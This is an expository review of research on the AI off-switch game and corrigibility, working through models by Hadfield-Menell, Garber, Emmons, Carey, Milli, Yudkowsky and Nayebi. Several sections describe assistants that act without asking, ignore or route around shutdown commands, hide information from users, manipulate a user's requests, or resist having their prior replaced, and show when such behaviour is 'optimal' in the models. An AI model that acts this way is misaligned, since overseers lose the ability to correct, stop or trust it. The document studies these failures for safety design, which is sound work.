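A correction is a decision by the human that overrides the assistant's best guess. If μ is positive, the assistant would have acted, so she corrects it by pressing the off-switch. If μ is negative, it would have switched itself off, so she corrects it by letting it act. The second term is the average loss these corrections would cause if they were unrelated to the true value of U.

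The first term is the benefit of her knowledge. It is the average of the slope π′(U), which measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when it becomes slightly better, multiplied by σ², the variance of the assistant's belief. Her judgment is therefore worth more when the assistant knows less. If she were on average less likely to allow better actions, the term would be negative and the assistant would never wait.

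The formula follows from an identity for normal distributions. For any smooth function f, E[U · f(U)] = μ · E[f(U)] + σ² · E[f′(U)]. Replacing f with π gives the value of waiting. If μ is positive, acting is worth μ, and subtracting this from the value of waiting leaves σ² · E[π′(U)] minus μ times the probability that the human presses the switch. If μ is negative, the alternative to waiting is worth 0, so nothing is subtracted.

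In the paper's example of when the assistant should not defer, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, so σ is small, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with whether the car is driving well, so π′ is close to zero. The second term therefore dominates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be "irresponsible" to give such a passenger control of the off-switch. They add that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, and that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

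Few people would want the toddler to control the off switch. But the car would treat an adult the same way if it wrongly judged her to be as unreliable as a toddler. The assistant in this model defers when it calculates that deference is useful, so an error in that calculation can remove the protection.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a simple rule for when this calculation favours waiting. With a normal belief and a Boltzmann-rational human, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

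|μ| ≤ βσ² / 2

A larger β again means a more reliable human, but both papers use β for the inverse. With β = 1 and σ = 1, the assistant waits if the action's average value is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the average is 0.6, it acts at once, even though it gives the action a 27% chance of being harmful. It does so because it expects most of the possible harm to be small, and a human with β = 1 often misjudges small amounts.

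Multiplying all the stakes by ten makes the left side of the rule ten times larger and the right side a hundred times larger, so an assistant that would not have waited before may wait now. In the subscription example, where the error rate is fixed, multiplying the stakes does not affect whether the assistant waits. Higher stakes therefore make an assistant more willing to defer only if people are more careful when more is at stake. The theorems assume a relationship between stakes and human error without proving it.

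### The cost of excess uncertainty

Since Δ grows with σ, a designer might want to make the assistant as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this strategy in a simulation of a designer building an assistant for an unknown customer. The designer knows how much customers value the action on average, and each customer gives the assistant a noisy estimate of the action's value to them. The designer can keep the assistant uncertain by programming it to treat these estimates as less reliable than they are.

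The assistant produced the most reward when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that further strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the reward. The loss was greater when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

For example, suppose a customer wants one dish from a menu of ten. The right dish is worth 10 to her and any other is worth −30. She gives the assistant a hint that identifies the right dish 90% of the time. The assistant can propose only one dish, and she accepts it only if it is right, so a wrong proposal earns 0. If the assistant trusts the hint, it earns 9 on average. If the designer has told it to ignore the hint, it proposes the right dish one time in ten and earns 1 on average, or 5 if the menu has only two dishes. The customer can reject every wrong dish, but she gets the right one only if the assistant proposes it.

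The loss comes from ignoring evidence. If asking has no drawbacks and the human is rational, an assistant with accurate uncertainty loses nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident assistant is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

### Repeated decisions and costly questions

Questions take up people's time. If this loss is a fixed amount c per question, the value of waiting falls by c. If the subscription user errs 10% of the time, asking her is worthwhile as long as c is below 4.6. If the probability of harm is 0.01 and she never errs, c has to be below 0.3. An assistant should therefore stop asking about decisions once it is nearly sure of them, even if some doubt remains.

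Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works through a similar threshold for a warehouse robot. The robot has detected that taking an item from a damaged shelf would bring down the stack. For an operator with one set of priorities, taking the item would mean an average loss of 840, while asking first means a loss of 100. If a request reliably led such an operator to stop the robot, asking would be worthwhile whenever the probability that she has those priorities is above 100/840, or about 12%. However, an operator who cannot see the damage may not stop the robot when asked.

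In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relaxed three assumptions of the original game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free. They began with a game of 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1. The assistant proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to switch off. It would have no reason to refuse if the game lasted a single round, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for now and propose the other action next.

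The assistant disobeys here because the human has only two replies and can't use either to ask for a different action. Freedman and Gleave therefore added a "wait" button, which rejects the proposal without switching the assistant off. A rational human would then press the off-switch only if no available action was worth taking, so the assistant again has no reason to resist.

This repair still requires a rational human, which is harder to assume in a long game. A plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action, so Freedman and Gleave expect human error to grow with the length of the plan. The human could approve each step separately, but longer plans would then require more questions. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would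 be practically useless. If questions burden the human, the best assistant sometimes acts without asking.

Freedman and Gleave point out that their assistants tended to fail in mild ways. Those that ignored a shutdown command usually paused or did something cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the proposal the human had just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In a comment on the post, Gleave wrote that an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain seems preferable to one that always asks, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. But an overconfident assistant may act without asking, and the harm may be done before the human can reject the action.

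*The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the demands on human attention more directly. It models when to use limited human oversight and does not rely on uncertainty about preferences.

### Learning what the human wants before deciding

In the original game, the assistant already has a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the assistant forms that belief. The human first sends a message consisting of her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos made with different amounts of butter. The assistant uses these choices to compute a posterior over her reward function. It can then adopt a new option, keep to what she would have done anyway, or let her decide between the two. She is boundedly rational, in that she often confuses options of similar value, both in the message and in the final decision.

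| | Assistant certain of the reward | Assistant uncertain of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal in some cases |

With a boundedly rational human, uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference but does not guarantee it. An assistant with no uncertainty believes it already knows the better option, so it expects that letting the human decide can only make things worse. If communication lowers its utility, this assistant won't defer to a rational human either, because it would otherwise be indifferent between deferring and acting on its own. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that, in practice, people who want to keep their off-switch should not penalise an assistant for asking questions.

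They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the reward function never deferred, as their theorem requires. Three methods of approximating the full posterior led to broadly similar decisions, although they differed in accuracy and in the computation they needed, so even a rough representation of uncertainty was much better than none. Benavoli and colleagues argue from this against learning people's preferences with ordinary neural networks. Their argument applies to any method that produces a single estimate, but an assistant that compared the estimates of many separately trained networks would have some measure of its uncertainty.

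They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who deliberately minimises her own reward. This is an odd description of a person who makes mistakes, but it doesn't affect the results of a game with two choices, since any mistake means picking the worse one. They also make the more serious criticism that the assistant in that model never learns the human's preferences from her behaviour, although such learning is the third of Russell's principles.

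Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend the game to people who cannot rank their options. They consider a person who cares about two conflicting things, such as the speed and thoroughness of an answer. If she has to choose every time, she may weigh them differently on different occasions and sometimes reverse her choice. She then looks to the assistant like someone who makes mistakes, so an assistant without uncertainty never defers to her.

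Developers usually collect the human judgments for RLHF through forced choices of this kind, a procedure the paper calls "flawed from the start". It recommends letting people answer that two options are incomparable, which restores the earlier results. The theorem supports a milder verdict, since an assistant that keeps track of its uncertainty may still defer to people who had to choose. For a machine that must obey a shutdown command whatever its task, the paper gives the command strict priority rather than relying on uncertainty alone, so no amount of reward from the task can outweigh it.

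### Two assistants and one human

Agrawal and colleagues showed that two assistants may each defer when alone but not when they work together. In their example, each assistant controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each assistant expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true profits but is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

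If the other campaign is off, each assistant expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. If the other assistant launches its campaign, waiting lets the manager run that campaign alone, which the waiting assistant expects to be harmful. The first assistant then expects to lose 0.18 by waiting and 0.10 by acting, so it acts. The second also prefers to act if the first does. The only stable outcome in which neither assistant randomises is that both launch without asking, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

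The assistants bypass the manager because she might choose badly. If she were perfectly rational, having more options could never lead her to a worse result, and waiting would be at least as good for each assistant as bypassing her, whatever the other did. Agrawal and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears if the profits of the two campaigns add up, since neither assistant's choice then affects what the other gains from waiting. They found that the problem returned under many other ways of combining the profits.

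*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two assistants that are unsure whether their interests conflict. Under some beliefs, one of the assistants became more willing to ask for supervision as the human became less rational, the opposite of what happens in the game with one assistant. So a designer who has checked that each assistant defers on its own would still have to check them together.

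## When the assistant knows things the human does not: the file-deletion game

The off-switch theorem assumes that the human knows what the assistant's action is worth to her. Often she doesn't, because its value depends on facts that only the assistant has checked. For example, a coding agent may have read thousands of files that its user has never opened. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption and kept the rest of the game. They proved that an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human may serve her best by sometimes acting without asking.

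In their version, chance first picks a state, which includes the facts of the situation and the human's preferences. Each player may see only part of it. The moves and the shared payoff are as before, and both players know the rules and the probability of every state. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

### Running code without asking

A user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job. It is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

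| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code she is approving. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

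The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when it has modern code, while the user follows the same rule as before. The code then runs in every state except the one where it would crash her computer, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. Waiting is still valuable for modern code, since an assistant that never waited would get an expected payoff of only 1/2.

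The user's decisions are rational given what she knows, but with legacy code they are backwards. She stops the action on version 1.0, where it is worth 3 to her, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. The assistant doesn't know which version she has, but it knows that she will decide wrongly on either. The original theorem rules this out by assuming that she allows an action only when it is good for her.

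### When one side can decide alone

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they add nothing to what the other player's observations already reveal about the state. If the assistant's observations are redundant, it can always wait and the players can still get the best possible payoff. If the human's observations are redundant, they can get that payoff without the assistant ever waiting. Both results hold even if neither player knows the whole state. For example, a user who is unsure whether some code will work can still make every decision about it, as long as the assistant has no evidence that she lacks.

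The original off-switch game meets this condition, because the human knows U and the assistant knows nothing that she does not. The opposite condition is harder to meet than it may sound, because the state includes the human's preferences. Her observations are redundant only if the assistant already knows everything she knows about her own wishes that bears on the decision. An assistant that has excellent sensors but is uncertain about her values falls between the two cases.

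A player can also make its own observations redundant by reporting them. In the file-deletion game, the assistant only has to say which kind of code it has. The user can then allow the code exactly when it suits her system, which raises the payoff to 2, and the assistant can always wait. The example therefore depends on the assistant being unable to send a one-word message. This limitation is odd for a machine that handles code, but it is more natural when the assistant would have to convey the contents of thousands of files.

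### Better information and less waiting

Designers might hope to get more deference by giving the human more information or the assistant less. Both measures can backfire. In a variant of the game, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the assistant has code of type A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
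| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of her version number. If that digit is 1, the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she stops it. If the digit is 2, she allows the code. The best assistant always waits, and the payoff is 1.

Suppose the user learns the full version number. She starts to allow code on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average, and still stops it on version 1.0. Her new rule is right for type B and wrong for type A on both versions. The assistant therefore runs type A without asking and waits for her decision only with type B, for a payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it still waited every time. The user gains from knowing more, but the assistant consults her half as often.

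In another example, the assistant fixes bugs but sometimes introduces new ones. If the code has few, some or many bugs, the assistant's help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice programmer and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. All six combinations are equally likely. The user knows her skill, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. If there are many bugs, the assistant fixes the code without asking, since both kinds of user want that. Otherwise it waits, so that novices can accept its help and experts can refuse it. The average payoff is 11/6, the highest possible.

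An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. Waiting in both cases would lose 2 points when an expert has many bugs, while acting in both would lose only 1 point when an expert has some. So it acts in both cases and asks only when there are few bugs. It waits less often than an assistant that can tell the two apart, and its payoff is lower, at 5/3.

Giving either side more information never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, but it can increase or decrease waiting. The players want the action to go ahead in good states and not in bad ones. New information lets them separate states they previously had to treat alike, and the best way to do so may involve more waiting or less.

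Limited communication can also reduce waiting. In the paper's example, the assistant sees X, Y or Z and the human sees 1, 2, 3 or 4. The published payoffs produce a tie, which disappears if one of them is slightly higher. With that change, and with all twelve combinations equally likely, the action is worth:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −30 | −3 |
| 2 | −30 | 15 | −3 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 | 4.5 |
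| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With no messages, the assistant does best by always waiting. The human allows the action only when she sees 4, and the payoff is 7.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it does best by using them to distinguish X from Y, so that she can also allow the action in the two states worth 15. To ask about Z as well, it would have to reuse one of the messages, which would make that message less informative. It therefore acts on Z without asking and earns 9.875, compared with 9.75 if it always waited. With a third message, it could go back to always waiting and earn 10.375. Garber and colleagues also vary the probabilities, and if Z is likely enough, the assistant with two messages hardly ever waits.

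Letting the human send messages can make the assistant wait for her more often, even though she can use them to tell it what she knows. In another of the paper's examples, letting her send one of two messages makes the assistant wait in more situations, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.3.

Waiting also conveys information. In the file-deletion game, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from its question that the code is modern. This inference doesn't change her decision, but a similar one would change the decision of Tong's warehouse operator. She believes there is a 30% chance that the shelf is damaged. Taking the item gains 430 if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it is damaged, so she expects an average gain of 49 and would approve. A robot that expects her approval has no reason to ask. If she took the question as a warning, she would stop the robot. Tong shows that she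 can learn to interpret the question this way over repeated rounds, from the outcomes she sees or from the robot's earlier questions.

### What the assistant lets the human see

Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's waiting implies and bases her decision only on her own observations. For her, more information can be harmful. Suppose she may be in situation 1, 2 or 3 and the assistant sees A or B, with all combinations equally likely. The action is worth 1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2, it is worth 2 if the assistant sees A and −3 if it sees B.

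If she can tell all three situations apart, she allows the action only in situation 1, and the payoff is 1/3. If she can't tell 1 from 2, she allows the action in both, because it is worth 0.25 on average. The assistant can then wait when it sees A and switch itself off when it sees B. This raises the payoff to 1/2, so an assistant that controlled what she saw would have a reason to show her less.

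*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this incentive more generally. It defines observation interference as taking an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same immediate reward and the same effect on the world. It proves that even an assistant that fully shares the human's goals must sometimes interfere to get the best result.

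One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is that it knows something it can't tell her. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user chooses from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the rest of her system. If it can't tell her, it does best by removing the incompatible versions from the list. This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or can communicate freely. However, Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take time to read and that people and machines may misunderstand each other.

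If the user knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, since she can infer that everything on it works. Emmons and colleagues proved that if we judge policies as a whole in this way, some optimal pair of policies never involves interference. This result is less reassuring for users who don't know how their assistant filters what they see.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. If she picks the best option in front of her, her choice may reveal little about the preferences that will matter later, so the assistant can benefit from changing what she sees to make her choice reveal more. This is closer to deception than shortening a list is, because she may be mistaken about the choice she faces. The incentive disappears if both players can communicate freely, since she can then state her preferences.

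Human error can also make it better to give the user less information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, she sometimes learns that the better setting is worth only 1, and she then picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, she treats the difference as 4, the average of 1 and 7, and errs only 2% of the time.

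This result depends heavily on the human model. Both documents identify the better setting, and a real person who had read either would probably choose it. People make mistakes when they have too much to read, but the Boltzmann formula doesn't include a document's length.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. The human saw one feature of each product, and the assistant saw another feature of some products and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, effectively making the choice for her. When she was more rational, hiding products was a trade-off, because it conveyed what the assistant knew but discarded what she knew. If the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the payoff. Its incentive to hide them was stronger when it knew more.

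Assistance games can also reward openness. Earlier work found that RLHF can give a system a reason to hide error messages in order to get better feedback. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. If the user then runs an experiment, she gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which earns her 0. The optimal assistant turns logging on, so she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked and earns 0.5 on average.

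### Whether more deference is better

Garber and colleagues' off-switch results assume a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking for feedback. These assumptions mostly favour deference, since human error, penalties for asking and repeated rounds can each give an assistant further reasons not to wait. A more serious limitation is that Garber and colleagues constructed their examples to prove that such cases exist, so the examples don't show how often similar payoffs arise in practice. They also prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently for every large game, so real assistants may not follow the best policies.

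In the file-deletion game, the user is better off when the assistant sometimes bypasses her. This result counts against relying on value uncertainty to keep the off-switch in use, but not against using it to serve people's preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point, that deference depends on who knows what as well as on calibrated uncertainty.

There are still reasons to want the assistant to defer more than the optimal policy requires. Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. The assistant may also be wrong about the facts. Suppose it mistakes one kind of code for the other with probability e. Always waiting is still worth 1, because the user's decisions don't depend on how the assistant reads the code. Running what it takes to be legacy code is worth 1.75 − 2e, which is better only if e is below 37.5%.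 But the assistant applies this test using its own estimate of e. If it is no better than chance and believes it never errs, it will bypass the user and earn 0.75 instead of 1.

If a designer wants shutdown to work even when the assistant expects a better result without it, they have to require this separately. Benavoli and colleagues require that the assistant neither block a shutdown command nor cause one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes utilities meant to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the partially observable game. Requiring the assistant to ask every time would be stricter. In the file-deletion game, that would reduce the payoff by 0.75 if the assistant couldn't say which code it had, but would not change it if the assistant could.

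## When the assistant's model of human values is wrong

The off-switch theorem assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the true reward are sound. But people want an off-switch mainly in case something has gone wrong, and the fault may lie in those beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an assistant a reward function with a programming error and asks whether the assistant would still obey a shutdown command.

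Nate Soares and colleagues had set the standard for such tests in 2015. In their definition, which Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote, a corrigible system

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they are broken
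- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

Soares and colleagues also gave a more specific version for a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, but have no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed. Any new systems it creates should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should carry out its task.

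### A reward with the wrong sign

In Carey's basic game, the assistant can carry out a safe plan or a risky one. The safe plan is worth 1 to the human. The risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends a plan, but the assistant chooses. It treats her recommendation as evidence about θ and assumes that she recommends the right plan more than 99% of the time.

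In 90% of cases the assistant has the correct reward function. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the assistant calculates the value of the risky plan as 2 + 52θ. The plan then appears to be worth either 2 or 54, both of which are more than 1. The assistant is still uncertain about θ, and its prior over θ is correct, but it carries out the risky plan whatever the human says because nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice.

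This harms her only if θ is 1, and the error coincides with that 5% of the time. Those cases lower her average result by 2.5. Even if she gives the best possible orders, the average is −1.05, so she would be better off without the assistant. The 10% error rate is only an assumption. If the rate were below about 6%, the average would be positive, but the faulty assistant would still ignore her.

Suppose the human can order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the assistant has started the risky plan but before the plan does any harm. A correctly programmed assistant would take the order as strong evidence that θ is 1, and stop. The faulty assistant calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 for either value of θ, so it concludes that the human must have ordered the shutdown by mistake, and continues.

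An error in the prior can have the same effect. Suppose the reward function is correct, but the assistant starts with too low a probability for θ = 1. If it assumes that the human gives the wrong order one time in 200, a shutdown order multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The assistant should stop once it gives θ = 1 a probability above 1/26, so a single order is enough if the prior probability was at least about 1 in 5,000. If the prior probability was zero, the assistant would never stop, however many orders it received.

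These examples are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which requires a correct posterior. An assistant can be uncertain and update by Bayes' rule without meeting that requirement, and it can then have no reason to obey because it is uncertain about the wrong thing.

### Patching the shutdown button

A programmer could hard-code the assistant to obey every shutdown order. The human could then always recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the assistant started on the risky one. She would get 1 from a correctly programmed assistant and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. If she recommended the risky plan whenever she wanted it, the average would rise to 1.45.

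This works only if the assistant passes through the stage at which the human can stop it. Carey next adds a second route to the risky plan that bypasses this stage. The faulty assistant has miscalculated what the human wants, so it expects her to let it continue, but it allows for a small chance that she will order a shutdown by mistake. It takes the second route to avoid that chance, and the losses of 50 recur.

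Giving the assistant a large reward for shutting down would stop it from avoiding the button. However, the correctly programmed assistant would receive the same reward, so both would shut down and the human would get nothing from either.

A method called utility indifference sets the reward more carefully. In the simple version that Carey tests, once the assistant has reached the button, shutting down earns it the reward it would expect from continuing. Very small differences then decide which route it takes. If bypassing the button would slightly reduce its reward, it takes the route by the button, where the human can stop it, so she can again get 0.9. If bypassing the button would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because it can use the shutdown hardware for something else, it does so and she loses again. Making it exactly indifferent between the routes would leave its choice undefined.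 If the human broke every tie, she would have to decide whenever a shutdown was possible, which would leave little point in giving the assistant autonomy.

The route around the button can also represent an assistant that removes its own shutdown mechanism or builds another system without one. Together, Carey's examples violate all of Soares and colleagues' shutdown requirements.

### When ignoring an order helps

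An assistant that obeyed every order would avoid these failures, but it would also carry out people's mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off. In its model, the human gives an order at each step and the assistant decides whether to follow it. The paper mostly analyses a simpler version in which the assistant's actions don't affect later situations. The "autonomy advantage" is the average reward the assistant gains by deciding for itself instead of always obeying.

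Milli and colleagues proved that the best assistant acts on the average reward in its posterior and that its autonomy advantage, the reward it expects to gain over an obedient assistant, is never negative. This assistant obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. At β = 1, where a higher β means a more rational human, a user who prefers coffee to tea by one point orders the wrong drink 27% of the time, so an obedient assistant loses an average of 0.27 points per order. An assistant that has learned her preference avoids this loss by always bringing coffee, which means disobeying 27% of her orders. At β = 0.5, she would order the wrong drink 38% of the time. The assistant would then have more to gain in the long run, but it would take longer to learn her preference because it would learn less from each order.

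The advantage depends on the assistant knowing which features of the world matter to her. Suppose she wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, always orders what she wants, and places two-thirds of her orders in the morning. If the assistant's model leaves out the time of day, the assistant will treat her evening orders as mistakes and start bringing coffee instead. It will then be wrong a third of the time, while an obedient assistant would never be wrong.

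Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. An assistant whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An assistant whose model contained extra, irrelevant features obeyed too often, but it still did better than the one that always obeyed and eventually gained as much as it would have with the right model.

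Extra features give the assistant more ways to explain an order. Suppose three hotels score −1, 0 and 1 on both quietness and location, and a user asks for the middle one because it is the only one that takes dogs. If the assistant considers only quietness and location, no weighting of the two makes the middle hotel the single best, so the assistant always overrides her. It can explain her order if its model also includes whether a hotel takes dogs.

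Milli and colleagues proposed a test for missing features based on the person's orders. The assistant uses maximum likelihood, ignoring its prior and choosing the weights that make the person's orders most probable. They proved that such an assistant follows a person's first order if any assistant that acts on an estimate of her reward would. Its actions also don't depend on the β it assumes, because a different β only rescales all the weights. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that had been the first. If it would have refused too many, its model probably lacks features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the results when features were missing and made no difference when they were not.

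The test can't catch every omission. The coffee drinker's evening orders make sense individually, so an assistant that ignores the time of day would pass the test and then bring her coffee at night. Carey describes a worse failure, where the assistant's software confuses a good action with a bad one. Whenever the human chooses the good action, the assistant records the choice it predicted, so it appears to understand her perfectly. After the test, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, it permanently ignores her orders to shut down.

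### Once there is nothing left to learn

Milli and colleagues also proved that an assistant that learns the true reward ends up following only orders that are already optimal, so the orders no longer affect what it does. In his Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this as a basic obstacle to using uncertainty to make AI corrigible.

Suppose three rewards are equally likely to be the true one. An assistant scores 10 points if it pursues the true reward and 0 if it pursues either of the others. People know the true reward and would score 7 points by themselves. If the assistant has to act at once, guessing scores 3.3 points on average, so it prefers to let people switch it off and do the job. But if it can stay on and watch them until it knows the true reward, it can then score 10. It prefers this to being switched off as long as learning reduces its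 score by less than 3 points. An assistant that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is still uncertain.

In the original off-switch game, the human's decision is the assistant's only new evidence about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an assistant with other sources of information might prefer those sources to the human.

Making the assistant believe that it can't learn from people doesn't solve the problem. In the example, it defers because people will pursue the true reward, but their behaviour therefore also reveals that reward. If people instead did something fairly good under all three rewards, watching them would reveal less, but a more capable assistant could probably find something even better under all three. And if the assistant could learn nothing about the reward from anything it observed, it would have no reason to defer and would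 act on the average reward.

Yudkowsky suggests that a corrigible assistant would have to expect its own conclusions to be wrong even after considering all the evidence, including people's attempts to shut it down. This seems hard to build in, because an ordinary Bayesian agent treats a shutdown attempt as one more piece of evidence, revises its beliefs and then acts on them with confidence.

### If the prior is right

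One reply is that an assistant with a correct prior stops deferring only because it has learned what people want, and that it then acts accordingly. Yudkowsky accepts this. He argues that if people knew how to write such a prior, they could build an AI with it and let it improve itself at any speed.

Carey and Everitt proved a version of the reply for shutdown. They assume that the assistant can shut itself down and that it knows the human's values and everything she has observed. They also assume that she never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better for her. Under these assumptions, the assistant shuts down whenever her observations imply that she would be better off if it did.

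Even then, the human may not be in control. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she asks. It ends the conversation at the right times, but if she wants to be obeyed, its behaviour is worth −1 to her, while shutting down would be worth 0.

This kind of decoding is also fragile. In another of their examples, an assistant can gain a little by manipulating the human. The manipulation garbles her requests, but the assistant thinks it can reverse the garbling. If it is right about how manipulation affects her, it earns more than 2/3 on average, but if it is wrong, it earns −2/3. An assistant that leaves her alone and does what she asks earns 2/3 either way.

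### If the prior excludes the truth

Uncertainty offers much less protection if the true reward is not among the possibilities the assistant considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that is meant to serve human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to study people and ask them questions. If its prior covers only colours of paperclip, no answer can teach it that people don't want the paperclips. Someone who checked only that the AI was uncertain and that it asked questions might think it was working well.

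Such an AI would also have a reason to resist attempts to replace its prior, because a new prior that led to fewer paperclips would be a loss under the rewards it considers possible.

The objection is most serious for a very capable assistant with a narrow prior. If the prior is broad and people still know much that the assistant doesn't, the assistant has reason to defer while it learns. The prior doesn't have to be accurate, since in Carey's game giving the truth a probability of 1 in 5,000 can be enough. But a prior broad enough to include everything that might matter is impractical to compute with. Carey points out that designers will have to use approximations, and any of these may contain errors.

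### Making shutdown a separate requirement

Carey concludes that shutdown should not depend on the rest of the system being correct, and proposes a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. Its code should be simple enough for programmers to verify. The rest of the assistant must have no incentive to damage the module and a small incentive to keep it. The failed patches show how hard it is to meet this condition by adjusting rewards.

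Carey and Everitt define a safe shutdown policy by three conditions. The assistant shuts down whenever the human tells it to. It ensures that she asks for a shutdown whenever, as far as she can tell, continuing would be worse for her. And it keeps shutdown from being harmful on average, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. If it meets all three, the human's expected reward is at least zero. But checking the last two conditions directly requires her true reward function, and a designer who had that could tell the assistant to maximise it.

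In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi avoids this requirement by giving the assistant five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference, which is 1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting or switching off without it
2. Access to the off-switch, with a penalty for changing the chance that it works
3. Truthfulness, which is 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise
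4. Low impact, with a penalty for changing what could be achieved afterwards
5. The task, whose value has a fixed upper and lower limit

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores. The weights are far enough apart that doing well at the task can't make up for a lapse in safety. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without asking loses 20 points on deference. Better scores for truthfulness, impact and the task could add at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so the assistant waits.

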